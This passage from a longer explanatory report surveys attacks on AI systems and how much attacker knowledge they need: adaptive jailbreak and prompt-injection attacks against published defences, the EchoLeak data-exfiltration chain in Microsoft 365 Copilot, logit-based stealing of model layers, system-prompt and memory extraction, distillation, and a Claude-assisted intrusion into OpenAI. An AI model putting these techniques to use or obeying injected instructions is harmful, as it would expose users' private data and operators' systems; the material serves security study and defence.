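| Substitute models, plus the target's training data and training procedure | 72.4%, 79.7% and 93.5% in three attacks |
| Full parameters | about 96% to 100% in four attacks |

One of the full-parameter figures is uncertain because the survey gives it as 95.56% in one place and 98.56% in another. A fourth substitute attack reached only 19.1% on the one classifier for which it had a usable result, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum left it out of their comparison.

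An attacker who has the parameters can do at least as well as one who sees only labels, since they could carry out the labels-only attack on a private copy. The table seems to show the opposite, but its attacks come from separate papers with different limits on the kind and amount of alteration. Some attacks could change every pixel very slightly, and one could completely repaint 1,024 pixels. The table also leaves out the number of queries, which is the main drawback of working from labels.

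The success rates also look inflated, because the classifiers mislabelled about a quarter of the photographs even before they were altered. An attack with a 72.4% success rate therefore caused only some of those errors. Its success rate also varied widely by classifier, from 89.6% on one to 45.4% on another, and a single attacker would care more about the rate for their particular target than about the average.

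The most important limit of these results is that the classifiers were undefended. The survey found only one ImageNet attack tested on classifiers trained to resist altered images. That attack used the full parameters and succeeded 68.5% of the time. None of the substitute attacks on ImageNet were tested on such classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, a substitute attack succeeded on 92.6% of pictures against undefended classifiers and 47.5% against defended ones. Against the strongest defended classifier it succeeded on 21.6%, but that classifier already misclassified 12.9% of unaltered pictures. These results are old and cover a narrow task, but they show that hiding an undefended classifier's parameters gives it very little protection.

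### A case where partial knowledge was not enough

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) found a clearer benefit from secrecy. A Bayesian model gives a range of possible answers with a probability for each, so its output shows how uncertain the prediction is. The researchers tried to shift the model's average prediction and, separately, to reshape the whole range, for instance by making its predictions seem much less certain.

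In the simplest test, the model predicted one number from two others. An attacker with partial knowledge lacked the training data and the model's starting assumptions, and prepared the attack with other data from the same source. With small changes to the input, this attacker shifted the average prediction about as well as one who knew everything, but did considerably worse with larger changes. When the attacker tried to quadruple the variance (a measure of uncertainty) without shifting the average, no attack succeeded, however large the change to the input.

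That result supports secrecy, but it comes from a toy problem with a difficult target. Even the fully informed attacker could not always reach the intended level of uncertainty, because inputs have to move well away from the training data before this kind of model's uncertainty rises much. Arce and colleagues describe obscurity as only a partial solution.

Their more realistic test imagined a winery that slightly misreports the chemistry of its wine to a rating agency. The agency's model predicts quality from 11 measurements, and the winery wants the predicted market value to reach 3. The researchers then took away different parts of the winery's knowledge:

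| What the winery lacked | Typical miss, at the largest change tested |
|---|---|
| The model's architecture | Almost none, as with full knowledge |
| Four measurements, but it kept the seven most useful ones | 0.43 |
| Two-thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| Four measurements, and it kept only the seven least useful ones | 1.36 |

The winery's attack worked almost as well when it didn't know the architecture, but much less well when it didn't know which measurements mattered. When the winery tried to change the whole range of predictions, only the attacker with the least useful measurements did much worse. A rating agency that wanted to keep one thing secret would do better to hide what it measures than what type of network it uses, although a winery might guess the important measurements from a wine textbook.

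### Attacks fitted to a language model's defences

Developers of language models often test their defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests prove little, because a real attacker will change methods after meeting a defence. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one.

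All the methods repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes an input, scores the system's response and uses the best attempts so far to write the next ones. The team ran the cycle with gradients, a language model trained to attack, an automated search and human volunteers. The paper distinguishes attackers who have the whole model, those who see a score for every possible next word, and those who see only the finished text.

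The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of the attacks on a fixed list but 96% of the attacks fitted to it. A method that adds protective wording to the prompt failed against 98% of jailbreak attempts. PIGuard, the best of the filters that look for injections, still failed 71% of the time.

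In testing, an automated search usually beat the MELON defence without knowing how it worked. MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user. The method assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the second run. Without any knowledge of MELON, the search still succeeded 76% of the time, because it found, by chance, injections that worked only in the real run. An attacker who had the paper and the code quickly learned to aim for such injections, and succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore helped, but much less than MELON's designers needed.

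Most of these attacks took few queries. The search made up to 800 attempts at each task in AgentDojo, a simulated office and travel service where software checks whether an agent sent the email or moved the file. With no added defence, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini. The MELON defence raised the median for GPT-5 Mini to 110. These medians exclude tasks on which the search never succeeded, so they understate how hard it was to attack the more resistant models.

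The benchmark's standard injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the search, which learns from the model's replies, succeeded on 75% of the tasks with no added defence and on 47% when the developer marked which text was trustworthy. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded on between 71% and 100% of the tasks, depending on the defence. In these tests, the choice of model often mattered more than the defence around it.

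An ordinary outsider would have found these attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether the defences could fail, so they gave the attackers a lot of computing power. For the trained attacker, they used a model that had no safety training and that the public can't obtain. When the search attacked filters, it also used the filter's confidence score for each attempt, which a company has no reason to show its customers. But some of the filters are free to download, so an attacker could get these scores from a private copy.

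Feedback mattered to the search for the same reason that scores matter to someone attacking an image classifier. The researchers explain that if the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, a near miss looks like a complete failure, and the search becomes little better than random guessing. They therefore gave the search the agent's full reply and had another model grade each attempt from 1 to 10. Someone who emails the appliance company's assistant and never hears back doesn't get this feedback.

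The volunteers needed less machinery. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they defeated every challenge. The automated search tried 29 of the same challenges and succeeded on 69%. But the group's success is weak evidence of what one person can do. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The study left out defences in which the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any outside material, so an injected instruction can't add a new action. The researchers skipped these because their attacks would certainly have failed in most of the tests. Such designs limit what an agent can do, since many useful tasks depend on what an email or web page contains, but they don't rely on hiding anything from the attacker.

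### How much an attacker needs to know about the task

An outsider who hides an instruction in an email usually doesn't know what the recipient will ask the assistant to do, but the attack can still work. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared injections prepared for one known request with injections prepared for a range of requests. The general ones did as well or better, and they also worked on requests and in settings that the researchers had not used to prepare them.

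This works because the model already has most of the information the attacker lacks. Its input contains the list of tools, the instructions for using them and the details of the current task. The injected text only has to get the model to use that information for the attacker's purpose. An outsider can therefore exploit an email tool without knowing how the programmers wrote it, as long as the model has the instructions for using it.

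The same study found that more access to a model did not always produce a better attack. On a small published model, a method that used the gradients succeeded 24.1% of the time, while a method that only read the model's replies and used another language model to improve each attempt succeeded 45.2% of the time. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to the gradient method, which they found unstable with a reasonable amount of computing. Text is made of separate units, and small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, so gradients are less useful for attacking with text than with pictures.

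Against GPT-5, the stronger target, the method that read replies succeeded only about 5% of the time on the study's main measure and about 30% on a looser one that allowed four independent attempts. Injections prepared on small published models did not transfer to GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues conclude that access to the target remains a real barrier, so an operator gains something by limiting who can send queries and how many they can send.

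### Transfer to newer models

Other tests from 2026 found more transfer, though seldom enough for an attacker to rely on. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) presents jailbreaks that keep the same meaning across different wordings. Several earlier methods had succeeded about 4% to 43% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against the newer GPT-5. The stronger of the paper's two new methods succeeded 46.7% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 18.7% of the time against GPT-5.

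Images altered to fool one model can also fool others. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), researchers used small published models to alter images, then gave the images to commercial models to try to make each one recognize something the attacker had chosen. They counted an attempt as successful if the result passed a similarity threshold of 0.8.

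| Target | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 13.2% | 30.7% |

GPT-5.4 was much harder to fool than GPT-4o, but Claude 4.7 was slightly easier to fool than Claude 4.6, so a newer version isn't always safer. The new method also used five substitute models instead of the earlier method's three, which may account for some of the improvement. The success rates also depend on the threshold. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which tested similar attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other commercial models, reports that success rates fell as the threshold became stricter.

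The attackers in that study prepared their pictures using only published models and queried the commercial ones afterwards. Someone using this approach needs no inside knowledge and makes no long series of suspicious queries that the operator could notice. Whether a misread picture does any harm depends on what the system does with the model's answer.

An attack that works on a company's smaller model can fail on its larger one. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks that plant text in an agent's long-term memory. The researchers fitted the attacks to GPT-5 Mini and used them unchanged on GPT-5. When the agent searched its stored text for relevant passages, the success rate fell only from 80% to 70%. When it kept past material in the model's input, the rate fell from 60% to 35%. With Mem0, a separate memory program, it fell from 85% to 0%.

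The researchers think Mem0 requires more exact formatting, so an attack that is slightly wrong for the new model fails completely. The attacker has incomplete knowledge of the surrounding software as well as of the model. Fitting the attacks directly to GPT-5 would probably have worked better, but the researchers judged it too expensive at the scale of their study. A criminal with one target would have to pay for far fewer tests.

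### How many attempts people needed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents. They succeeded 8,648 times across 13 models and 41 scenarios. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it.

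Every model failed some of the time. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%, or about one in 200) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%, or about one in 12). For some combinations of model and scenario, no attempt succeeded.

Low rates of this kind are less reassuring to an operator because attackers didn't soon run out of ideas. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, so later attempts succeeded about as often as earlier ones. A patient attacker whom nobody stops could expect to succeed eventually, at least in scenarios where success is possible. But an operator who notices the first fifty failures has a good chance of stopping the attacker before an attempt succeeds.

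Those odds probably overstate what a stranger could do. The competitors saw the conversation in which their text would appear, knew the exact action they wanted the agent to take, and could see which tools it had used, though not the tools' full definitions. They could also watch the result and try again. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a real attacker would first have to discover much of this, and they treat their results as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn with an agent. Skill also varied, and a small number of participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes.

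The competition also produced mixed evidence on whether attacks transfer from one model to another. The researchers found general strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. They also published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, a family of published models, but failed against every closed model in the competition. Someone who practises only on a free model may therefore end up with attacks that don't work on other models.

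### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using the emails, files and chats that its user can open. Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft and described it publicly in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft said the weakness had not affected any customers.

The attacker had to email someone who used Copilot. The recipient didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question that seemed related to the email, Copilot could retrieve it along with internal documents. Instructions in the email then led Copilot to put private information into the web address of an image. When the recipient's browser tried to load the image, it sent that information to the attacker.

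Aim Labs had to get past several protections. It avoided Microsoft's filter for prompt injections by wording the instructions as if they were meant for a human reader. The software removed ordinary links to outside sites but missed links written in a less common form. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but the researchers found that some of these belonged to Microsoft services that would pass a request on to another site.

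The researchers had to understand how Copilot retrieved messages and displayed its answers, which outsiders can study by using the product. The attack did not require the model's weights, Microsoft's source code, or knowledge of the victim's question or the contents of their files. Aim Labs described filling a long email with many different subjects so that Copilot would be likely to retrieve it for at least one of the victim's questions. The attacker would not see Copilot's answer, but would know the attack had worked when the stolen information arrived.

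## How much of the hidden system can be reconstructed from outside?

Aim Labs attacked Copilot without seeing its hidden parts, but other researchers have tried to work out what such parts contain. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, structure or behaviour from its outputs. People also try to recover text stored outside the model, such as the system prompt and saved personal details. How much they recover depends partly on whether the provider returns only text or also the model's scores for possible next words.

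### The last layer of a language model

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, the model condenses the preceding text into a hidden vector, a list of *d* numbers. The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix *W* to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than *d*. Meta's first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a *d* between 4,096 and 8,192.

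Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference in size to recover part of several commercial models. A toy model with five tokens and *d* = 2 shows how:

| Token | Row of *W* | Score when the hidden vector is (3, 1) | Score for (1, 2) | Score for (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oven | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| fridge | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
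| kettle | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| refund | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| hello | (1, 3) | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Each score is the first number in the row times the first number in the hidden vector, plus the product of their second numbers. With the hidden vector (3, 1), the score for "refund" is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5.

The attacker sees only the three columns of scores, but can notice that the last column is twice the first minus the second. This is because (5, 0) is 2 × (3, 1) − (1, 2), and the final layer preserves such relations. Any other hidden vector is also some combination of (3, 1) and (1, 2), so every further column of scores will be a combination of the first two. Five scores could vary in five independent ways, but these vary in only two, so *d* must be 2.

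If the hidden vectors are the columns of a matrix *H* and the corresponding lists of scores are the columns of a matrix *Q*, then *Q* = *WH*. The rank of *Q*, the number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed *d*, and it equals *d* once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts.

Computers round their numbers, so real lists are never exact combinations of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The variation drops sharply after about *d* directions. For one published model with a *d* of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, which has a *d* of 768, it came at 757, because the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

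The same calculation almost gives the matrix *W* itself, but different matrices can produce identical scores. For example, halving every number in *W* and doubling every number in the hidden vectors would leave every score unchanged. More generally, (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*) = *Wh* for any invertible matrix *G*, so the attacker recovers *W* only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix.

### What the attack cost and how providers responded

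Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's service returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, for example to keep a model to a fixed format. An attacker could use this setting to push unlikely tokens into the top five, read their probabilities and work out the original scores.

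| OpenAI model | *d* | Cost of finding *d* | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the tests and confirmed the sizes. The researchers did not extract the last three matrices because they wanted to protect the weights. One person could have afforded any of these attacks, but finding *d* for a GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million queries, which an attentive operator might have noticed.

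OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. In the paper, the attack was about ten times cheaper when a customer could set a logit bias and see probabilities in the same request, so forbidding the combination makes the attack more expensive but not impossible. With logit bias alone, an attacker can keep raising a token's score until the model chooses it, which reveals how far behind the score was. Removing logit bias altogether would stop the attacks in the paper, but customers would lose a useful feature.

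*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer allow the particular queries behind the attack, so it mostly can't be run in its original form. The restrictions may not have been complete, because *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) still described OpenAI's interface as offering logit bias and the probability of the most likely token.

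Providers can also alter the scores they return. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* proposes doing this to hide *d*, and Carlini and colleagues showed that it could make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide. Simple random noise may be less useful. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added noise to a small test model's scores and could still find *d* when the noise was roughly as large as the scores, though the recovered matrix became less accurate.

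### What the remaining scores reveal

Some services still return a short list of likely tokens with their probabilities. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that even the scores of the top 20 tokens contain information about the model's input that the user did not ask about. A program trained on as few as 100 examples could guess some of it better than chance. Shortening the list therefore gives only partial protection.

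Returning scores can also benefit customers. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) independently found the same weakness as Carlini and colleagues, and argues that customers can use it to detect unannounced changes to a model. Customers have some reason to check. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies, describes an audit of companies that run Meta's published models for others. On 11 of the 31 services tested, the outputs differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released.

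### Copying behaviour without recovering weights

A competitor may not need to know a model's weights if it can train another model to give similar answers, a method called distillation. The competitor sends the original model many prompts and trains its own model on the replies. Companies also do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The copy can have a different architecture and different weights, and it may be good at only the tasks that the prompts covered.

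Studies differ on how much a model learns by copying another. One cited by Zhou and colleagues found that imitation mostly transfers style and seldom improves accuracy or ability. More recent work suggests that how much the copy learns depends on what the copier collects. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers hide it or show only a summary, partly to make copying harder. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden reasoning through the ordinary interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but could no longer do so after they told the companies.

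Panfilov and colleagues also describe another team's experiment that shows why the reasoning is valuable. The team sent 10,000 prompts to GPT-5.4 mini and used the replies to train a small published model. Trained on the answers alone, the small model solved 68.4% of a set of mathematics problems. It solved 76.0% when the team added an approximate reconstruction of the reasoning to the training data. One person could send 10,000 prompts, so copying a narrow skill doesn't require a large organisation.

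Copying many skills takes far more queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What the prompts concentrated on |
|---|---|---|
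| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The total averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says that individual prompts could also look harmless, and that it recognised the campaigns because similar prompts recurred across many accounts. Resellers ran the accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned, and one ran more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

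Anthropic has an interest in these claims. It competes with the companies it accuses, and in the same post it argues for export controls on advanced chips, which would make it harder for those companies to train models. It says it identified them from internet addresses, account data and information from other firms, but it didn't publish that evidence. It also says the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it didn't measure how much the copied answers improved anyone's model. Fortune (2026), reporting the accusation, asked where standard industry practice begins.

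### System prompts and the model's identity

Extracting a system prompt often requires no mathematics. According to Zhou and colleagues, researchers have done it reliably with simple text queries, including on commercial products. Telling the model to keep its prompt secret is a weak defence because the model receives that instruction and the attacker's request as parts of the same text, and nothing outside the model enforces the distinction between them.

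An attacker can also reconstruct a hidden prompt less directly, from token probabilities. Nazir and colleagues trained a separate model to do this using the probabilities the target gives as it writes its reply. The target's hidden vector reflects the prompt, and the low-dimensional pattern that Carlini and colleagues used lets an attacker capture the vector's contents from only about *d* scores. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues put this at about 4,600 scores instead of 100,277, based on the estimate of the model's *d* in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the model's *d*, but another team was able to estimate it too.

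Nazir and colleagues tested the method on published Llama models. On a set of coding instructions given to Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 60% of the hidden prompts word for word. The best earlier method that used only the model's text recovered 17%. On the same test with the newer Llama 3, the new method recovered 22%, which the researchers suggest may be due to that model's more thorough safety training. These prompts were ordinary user instructions, and the paper describes system prompts as a harder target. The attack also takes a great deal of preparation, since the team trained its recovery model on the target's responses to two million prompts. Collecting that many responses is much easier with a downloaded copy than with a paid service.

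An outsider can also find out which model an application uses. Zhou and colleagues describe LLMmap, a tool that sends a few carefully chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. It distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, even when the application's system prompt was unknown. A customer would need a few minutes to do this with the appliance company's assistant.

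### Private content in an assistant's memory

Some assistants store details from earlier conversations and add them to the model's input when they seem useful. In *SPORE*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who can send messages to the assistant could extract these details. They used 560 test cases containing social security numbers, bank account numbers, addresses and similar information.

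The black-box attacker saw only the assistant's text and ended up with a short list of possible secrets. The grey-box attacker also saw the ten most likely tokens at each step, with their probabilities, and used them to produce a single answer.

| Target and number of attacks on each secret | Text only | Text and token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one attack | 69.5% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4, up to five attacks | 93.9% | 91.3% |
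| GPT-5.4-mini, one attack | 60.5% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, up to five attacks | 89.6% | 69.3% |

The two columns define success differently, so they can't show whether more information made the attack worse, as it seems to have done in three of the four comparisons. The text-only attack counted as a success if the secret was among up to 20 candidates, and finding the right one took about five guesses on average. The attacker with probabilities didn't have to guess. This matters if the secret is a phone password and the phone locks after three wrong attempts. An attacker with unlimited guesses would gain little from the probabilities.

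The text-only attack also succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 70.4% of first attempts, while two older attacks never did. Existing defences had mixed results. One designed against prompt injection cut the text-only attack's success rate from 35.0% to 3.2% on Qwen3.6-Plus, but only from 69.5% to 66.3% on GPT-5.4.

All these figures apply only when the secret is already in the model's input and the attacker can talk to that assistant. A customer of the appliance company could extract another customer's address this way only if the surrounding software had given that address to the model. If the software loads only the logged-in customer's records, the attack can return only the attacker's own address.

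Private content can also leak without appearing in the attacker's own conversation. Many services save their work on the opening of a prompt, so another prompt with the same opening gets a faster response. An attacker can time responses to test guesses about what other customers have sent. Zhou and colleagues report an audit from late 2024 in which 8 of 17 commercial providers saved work in this way, and 7 of the 8 shared it between customers. In another study, researchers used the sizes of data packets in encrypted traffic between users and commercial assistants to work out the lengths of the tokens. From those lengths, they reconstructed 29% of the responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Limiting the scores that a model returns does not reduce either leak.

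### Facts about the training data

Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack that made ChatGPT do this about 150 times as often as in normal use. They also report that repetition is more common in larger models and for text that appears many times in the training data. Telling whether a model was trained on a particular document is much harder. In a large test on models with known training data, the available methods did barely better than guessing.

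An attacker may instead want a fact about the whole dataset, such as what share of a hospital's patients have a certain disease. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) compared what black-box and grey-box attackers could learn. They further trained each of three published models on conversations between patients and doctors. The attacker had to estimate the percentage of patients who were women.

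The black-box attacker had the model generate many medical conversations and counted how many involved women. The grey-box attacker also knew which published model the hospital had started from, how the hospital had trained it, and how many conversations it had used. This attacker had similar conversations too, and used all of this to train at least 35 substitute models on data with different proportions of women and learn which words became more or less common as the proportion changed.

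The result depended on what the target had learned to write. Some targets learned to give only the doctor's answer, as a medical chatbot would, while others learned to continue either side of the conversation. The table gives the average error in percentage points over datasets in which 30%, 50% and 70% of the patients were women.

| Published model | Doctor's answers: black-box | Doctor's answers: grey-box | Both sides: black-box | Both sides: grey-box |
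|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Extra knowledge roughly halved the attacker's error when the model had learned only the doctor's answers, because patients' sex is usually revealed in their own messages. When the model had learned both sides of the conversation, the black-box attacker did slightly better than the one with extra knowledge, with far less work. For Llama 3, about 500 generated conversations brought the error below two points.

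The grey-box attacker's advantage also depended on knowing which model the target was built from. In a test against Llama 1 models that gave only the doctor's answers, the researchers had the attacker train the substitutes from Llama 3 instead. The error rose from about 7 points to 20 when the true share was 30% or 70%. A tool that identifies the original model could therefore be very useful to this attacker, if it still works after the additional training.

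The black-box method was less successful with some medical facts. Its estimates of the share of conversations about mental disorders were off by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. For childbirth the error was 4.6 to 8.0 points, which is large given that the true share was 10.6%. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the original models less likely to write about childbirth.

### What nobody has recovered

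No published attack has recovered the full weights of any of the most capable AI models from their outputs. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer and saw no obvious way to reach the next. Earlier researchers had copied whole networks almost exactly, but the networks were small and simple, and the attackers could change their inputs by tiny numerical amounts. Zhou and colleagues list 25 types of attack, none of which recovers a complete large model.

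Khilar uses a toy network with another layer below the last one to explain part of the difficulty. An attacker can learn about a layer only from the inputs that reach it. These inputs left 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one matrix undetermined, so someone could change them together in many ways without altering any output. More queries wouldn't determine them. This was a small test by one researcher, and it doesn't show that a model is safe from copying, since an attacker could use different weights that gave the same outputs. But nobody has a practical method of finding such weights for a model with billions of them. Someone who wants the original weights has to break into the machines that store them or get help from a person with access.

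Some details that outsiders can recover are more useful for a later attack than others. Knowing which model an application uses helps an attacker choose a substitute model for preparing jailbreaks. A system prompt may list the assistant's tools and the rules it must follow, so an attacker who recovers it can learn what to ask for and which instructions to get around. Passwords and account numbers from an assistant's memory may be usable immediately.

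The value of *d* and the final matrix are mainly of commercial interest, because they give competitors a clue to the model's total size. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, though they thought it might improve other attacks. The composition of a training set is also mostly a business secret, unless it exposes something sensitive about a hospital or its patients. A distilled copy is valuable as a product, and an attacker can also use it as a substitute model. Someone who wants to misuse the appliance company's assistant would probably find eight questions that identify the model more useful than its final layer.

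## Once an attacker knows one weakness, what else is needed to use it?

An attacker who has found a weakness may still lack a working exploit, a way to reach the vulnerable machine, or anything worth taking once inside. In July 2026, three security researchers faced all three problems while breaking into OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They uploaded a picture to a discussion forum and eventually gained access to the company's private code, without touching a model's weights or using prompt injection.

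### The Hacktron intrusion

Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini work at Hacktron, a startup that looks for weaknesses in other companies' software. In *Hacking OpenAI*, written under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), they say they began examining the forum's software on 23 July and took control of its server early on 25 July. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal's report, also gives 23 July as the start. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, puts the events in June, including Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5 on the 24th. June is almost certainly a mistake, because Hacktron's timeline lists the events of 25 July nearly hour by hour.

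The researchers knew from studying OpenAI's services that people could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. They suspected that whoever controlled the forum's server could use it to get into other OpenAI services, but they had no way to run their own code on that server. The forum uses Discourse, an open-source program that they had examined before and considered a hard target, so they looked at the programs Discourse depends on.

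Discourse checks most uploaded pictures with one tool but passes pictures in a less common format to another, which opens them with a free image library called libheif. Anyone who could upload a picture to the forum could therefore send libheif a file of their choice. To exploit this access, the researchers still needed a fault in the library.

The fault was already public but hard to recognise, because the library's developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier without describing the change as a security fix. Discourse used the version of the library supplied by Debian, a Linux distribution, and that version did not include the change. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of Discourse and asked it to inspect the library, and the model found that some security fixes were missing. A human expert could have made the same comparison, but would first have needed a reason to look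 at this library.

### An exploit that worked only on a copy

The fault was a buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a picture, and a malformed file makes the program write past the end of it, over data that belongs to other parts of the program. An attacker who controls what gets overwritten can sometimes make the program run their commands, but they usually need to know where certain code or data is in memory.

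According to Deutscher, the first exploit worked on Hacktron's own copy of Discourse but failed on OpenAI's forum, because the forum used address space layout randomisation (ASLR). This safeguard puts a program's code and data in unpredictable places in memory. If the computer chooses among 2²⁸ positions, a blind guess is right about once in 268 million tries, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Researchers can look up the positions or switch ASLR off on their own copy, but on somebody else's server they need another way to find the positions, such as a second fault that makes the program reveal part of its memory.

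TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* suggests the first attempt achieved less than this. It quotes the researchers as saying Opus 4.8 "struggled across several sessions to produce a working exploit", and credits Opus 5 with the version that worked on the local copy. In each account, the older model didn't get the researchers into the forum.

While the researchers were stuck, Anthropic happened to release Opus 5. They had an agent running the new model work repeatedly on a local copy of Discourse, and within hours it produced an exploit that also got past the forum's memory randomisation. The copy served the same purpose as a substitute model, but it matched its target more closely than most substitutes do because anyone can install the same open-source program that the target runs.

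### From the forum to the private code

The researchers could now read the forum users' sign-in tokens, the strings of characters that show a website who has already logged in. A forum token should work only on the forum, but they tried some elsewhere and, Mint reports, found "to their surprise" that ChatGPT accepted them. This access came from OpenAI's configuration error, and they could not have gained it by working on the image library alone.

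Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's account on GitHub, a service that stores code. The researchers could ask that employee's ChatGPT account to read the files there, so they didn't have to break into GitHub or learn how OpenAI organised its files. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the repository contained the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not its model weights.

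As proof, the researchers proposed a harmless change to a documentation file, which OpenAI did not accept. They had reported the forum break-in before they entered the employee's account, and they stopped soon after proposing the change. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. The company later paid the researchers $6,500 for the sign-in flaw but noted that its bounty programme excluded testing of the forum.

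The intrusion required two separate mistakes. If OpenAI had limited the tokens to the forum, the image flaw would have exposed the forum and its users but not the private code. If Discourse had used the corrected image library, the researchers would have needed another way to get the tokens.

### What a description of the flaw is worth

Experiments can show how much each piece of information matters, which a single intrusion can't, by giving the same attacker more or less information about the same flaws. The tests below cover software in general, including websites, browsers and programming languages. Few of the targets are AI systems, but most AI systems run on software of this kind.

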